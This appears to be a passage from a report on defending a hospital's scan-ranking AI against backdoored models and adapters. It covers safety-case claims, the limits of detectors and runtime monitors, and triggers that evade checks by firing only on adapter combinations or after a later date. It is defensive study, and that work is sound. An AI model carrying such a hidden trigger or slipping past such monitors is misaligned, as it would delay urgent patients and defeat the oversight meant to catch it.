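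The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is more relevant to monthly updates. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, but it can make changes described in an authorised plan without returning to the agency. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that a plan describe each change, set out how the manufacturer will test it against criteria fixed in advance, and assess the benefits and risks. A significant change that doesn't follow the plan probably needs a new submission.

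Such a plan would suit a system with 20 adapters and monthly updates, but it could let a backdoored adapter through without further review. If the plan's criteria measured only accuracy on ordinary requests, the adapter would meet them. The plan should therefore include the backdoor checks, their thresholds and the list of permitted combinations.

Operators in aviation, road transport and industrial control need to check whether their sector's own guidance covers hidden triggers and sets a test for them. A company could follow the AI Act and the FDA's draft guidance and still supply a medical system whose model has an undetected backdoor. Regulators can hardly require a detection rate that no detector reaches, but they could already require suppliers to report the rates they measured and the kinds of backdoor they tested for.

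### A safety case for the hospital

The table sets out the smaller claims that would support the hospital's main claim.

| Claim | Evidence available today | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only known modules run, in permitted combinations | Hashes, signatures and a loading program that refuses anything else | Some suppliers don't sign their files, and nothing ties each ranking to the weights that produced it |
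| No single adapter has a backdoor | Weight scans, and a trigger search that found 20 of 24 backdoors in adapters | Those backdoors gave a fixed reply, which is easier to spot than a wrong ranking |
| No combination of adapters has one | Checks of all 216 permitted combinations, with at most one adapter from each supplier | The checks have no measured detection rate for triggers that work only on a combination |
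| The base model has no backdoor | A hash that matches the developer's | The hash would also match if the model had a backdoor at release |
| The monitor catches a trigger in use | A monitor that flagged every attack of four kinds on adapters, and 67% of a fifth kind | Those attacks caused obvious misbehaviour |
| Urgent patients get their scans in time even if a backdoor works | Rules that set a minimum rank, and doctors who rank flagged requests | Some urgent requests match no rule |
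| The other claims stay true after an update | New checks of every combination affected | A trigger that depends on a later date can pass them all |

To see which claims matter most, the hospital can assume that every claim about finding a backdoor is false. The main claim still holds for patients whose requests match a fallback rule, because the model cannot lower the rank that the rule sets, but it fails for other urgent patients. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how many urgent requests match no rule, which the hospital can count in its past records. If the rules match 900 of 1,000 urgent requests a day, the other 100 patients depend on the model and the monitor. The hospital could add more rules, but broader rules would also rank more routine requests as urgent.

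Those 100 patients need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. One option is to send each ranking to the doctor who ordered the scan, since that doctor knows the patient and can object. The hospital can measure how well this works by occasionally showing doctors a wrong ranking while keeping the right one in the queue. If they object to 70 of 100 wrong rankings, a backdoor would still delay about 30 of every 100 patients it targeted. The hospital should run these tests on Friday evenings and at other busy times, since an attacker would choose those times.

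Reese and colleagues found that attackers had much more room to hide a backdoor in very large networks doing simple tasks. Sorting requests into a few levels of urgency is a simple task for a model with billions of parameters, so the hospital should test whether a much smaller model, which is also easier to scan, sorts them about as well.

Somebody outside the project should try to break the argument, because the people who wrote it will tend to overlook its weak steps. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) or a certification body. A certification body seems more practical for hospitals. It could train one large set of test adapters for each common base model, which few hospitals could afford to do alone, and keep that set secret from suppliers.

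### Research that would close the gaps

Reese and colleagues write that other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, are intended to continue TrojAI's work. They also list what TrojAI left undone, including work on models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents. Six results would matter most for the hospital's safety case.

A detector should work on a new base model without recalibration. Its developers would set the threshold using some model families, and testers would then try it on at least three others. The detector would meet the standard described in the previous section if, for each new family, it flagged none of 299 clean adapters and caught all 29 adapters with each kind of backdoor. One possible approach when there are few reference models comes from TrojAI, where a team trained several "student" models to imitate the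 suspect model, then compared them with a statistical test. They found discrepancies when the suspect had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful methods of its kind, though training several copies of a large language model could be expensive.

Large mixture-of-experts models need their own blind test, because the Jane Street organisers changed only attention matrices. Testers could put backdoors into a model of more than 100 billion parameters in four places: attention, frequently used experts, rarely used experts and the router. Success would require a good detection rate for each place separately. Testers could keep costs down by using adapters on one shared base model, but this would leave backdoors from pretraining untested. Testing those would require training at least a few models from scratch.

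The main obstacle to checking combinations of modules is the number of pairs on a large hub. A useful check therefore has to examine each adapter once and identify the few pairs worth running together. A method would be convincing if it found all 29 colluding pairs hidden among thousands of ordinary adapters, including pairs that also need a trigger in the input, with no more than about ten runs per adapter. A proof that adapters with some easily checked property can never collude would be better still.

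The test against attackers who know the detector, described in the previous section, should also measure how much computing it takes to evade the detector, so the attacking team should work within a fixed computing budget. If the team succeeds within a few hours, the detector gives little protection against a competent attacker. If several teams with large budgets produce only adapters whose backdoors work less than 1% of the time, operators would have good reason to rely on it. The test should stay open to new teams afterwards, as contests to break ciphers do, because one team's failure is only weak evidence that the next will fail.

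Researchers need to measure how often a runtime monitor misses triggers that appear once and lead to an ordinary-looking wrong answer. They should count backdoors rather than requests, because catching 299 requests that contain the same trigger tests the monitor on only one backdoor. To succeed, the monitor would have to catch the first triggered request for all 29 backdoors of each kind while flagging no more than 0.1% of clean requests. At least one kind should be triggered by a request's meaning.

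Guarantees are most likely for modules that can do very little. Suppose a ranking module's input consists of ten coded fields, such as pain or breathing difficulty, each with four ordered levels, and no free text. It has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. At 1,000 a second, the hospital could run them all in about 17 minutes and store every answer.

No doctor could read a million rankings, but a program could check that making one field more severe never lowers the rank. It would need to make 10 × 3 × 4⁹, or about 7.9 million, comparisons between stored answers. To pass this check, a backdoor that ranked one serious combination low would also have to rank every milder combination low, so doctors would be much more likely to notice the errors. The guarantee would cover only the exact version tested, and only if that version always gives the same answer to the same input. The approach would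 succeed if such a module ranked real requests nearly as well as a language model that reads the whole text. If the module ranked them much worse, the hospital would lose much of the benefit it wanted from AI.

### Using such models now or waiting

Reese and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which combines careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. This recommendation supports using the models now, with a risk assessment for each use. Organisations already depend on people whose loyalty they can't verify, and they manage the risk by limiting what any one person can do. Delay would also keep patients waiting on the slower system that the model would replace.

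The same report gives a first reason to wait when it calls large language models an unsolved security challenge. Most of the recommended layers of defence are weak against a well-hidden backdoor, and adding more may help little if they all miss the same attacks. A backdoored model could also affect far more requests than a dishonest clerk, who can mishandle only a few a day, because the model ranks all 20,000.

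The disagreement depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would cause. As a rough example, suppose the model prevents 200 dangerous delays a year, and a successful attack would cause 1,000 before anyone stopped it. If at most one attack happens in a year, using the model reduces harm on average only if the yearly chance of an attack is below 20%. Nobody knows that chance. But if fallback rules and doctors limited the harm from an attack to 100 delays, the model would prevent more delays than it caused even with one successful attack every year. Limiting the harm is therefore more useful than estimating the chance of an attack. The average doesn't show who is harmed, however. A backdoor could target the patients of one clinic, and the hospital might reasonably refuse that risk even if the model reduced total harm.

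Whether a safety-critical system can use one of these models depends on whether something independent of the model can limit the harm in time. When a model ranks scan requests, a doctor often has minutes or hours to correct the ranking. A model that steers a vehicle or controls a power station may leave only seconds. Reese and colleagues warn that a hidden trigger in energy production could cause catastrophic outages. Where no simple controller can take over that quickly, operators should keep these models out of the safety-critical function until detection is much better.

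An operator that decides to wait can still run the model without acting on its output, and compare its rankings with the doctors'. This would reveal ordinary errors and supply data for a monitor's baseline. It would provide little evidence about backdoors, because an attacker has no reason to use the trigger before the rankings affect patients.
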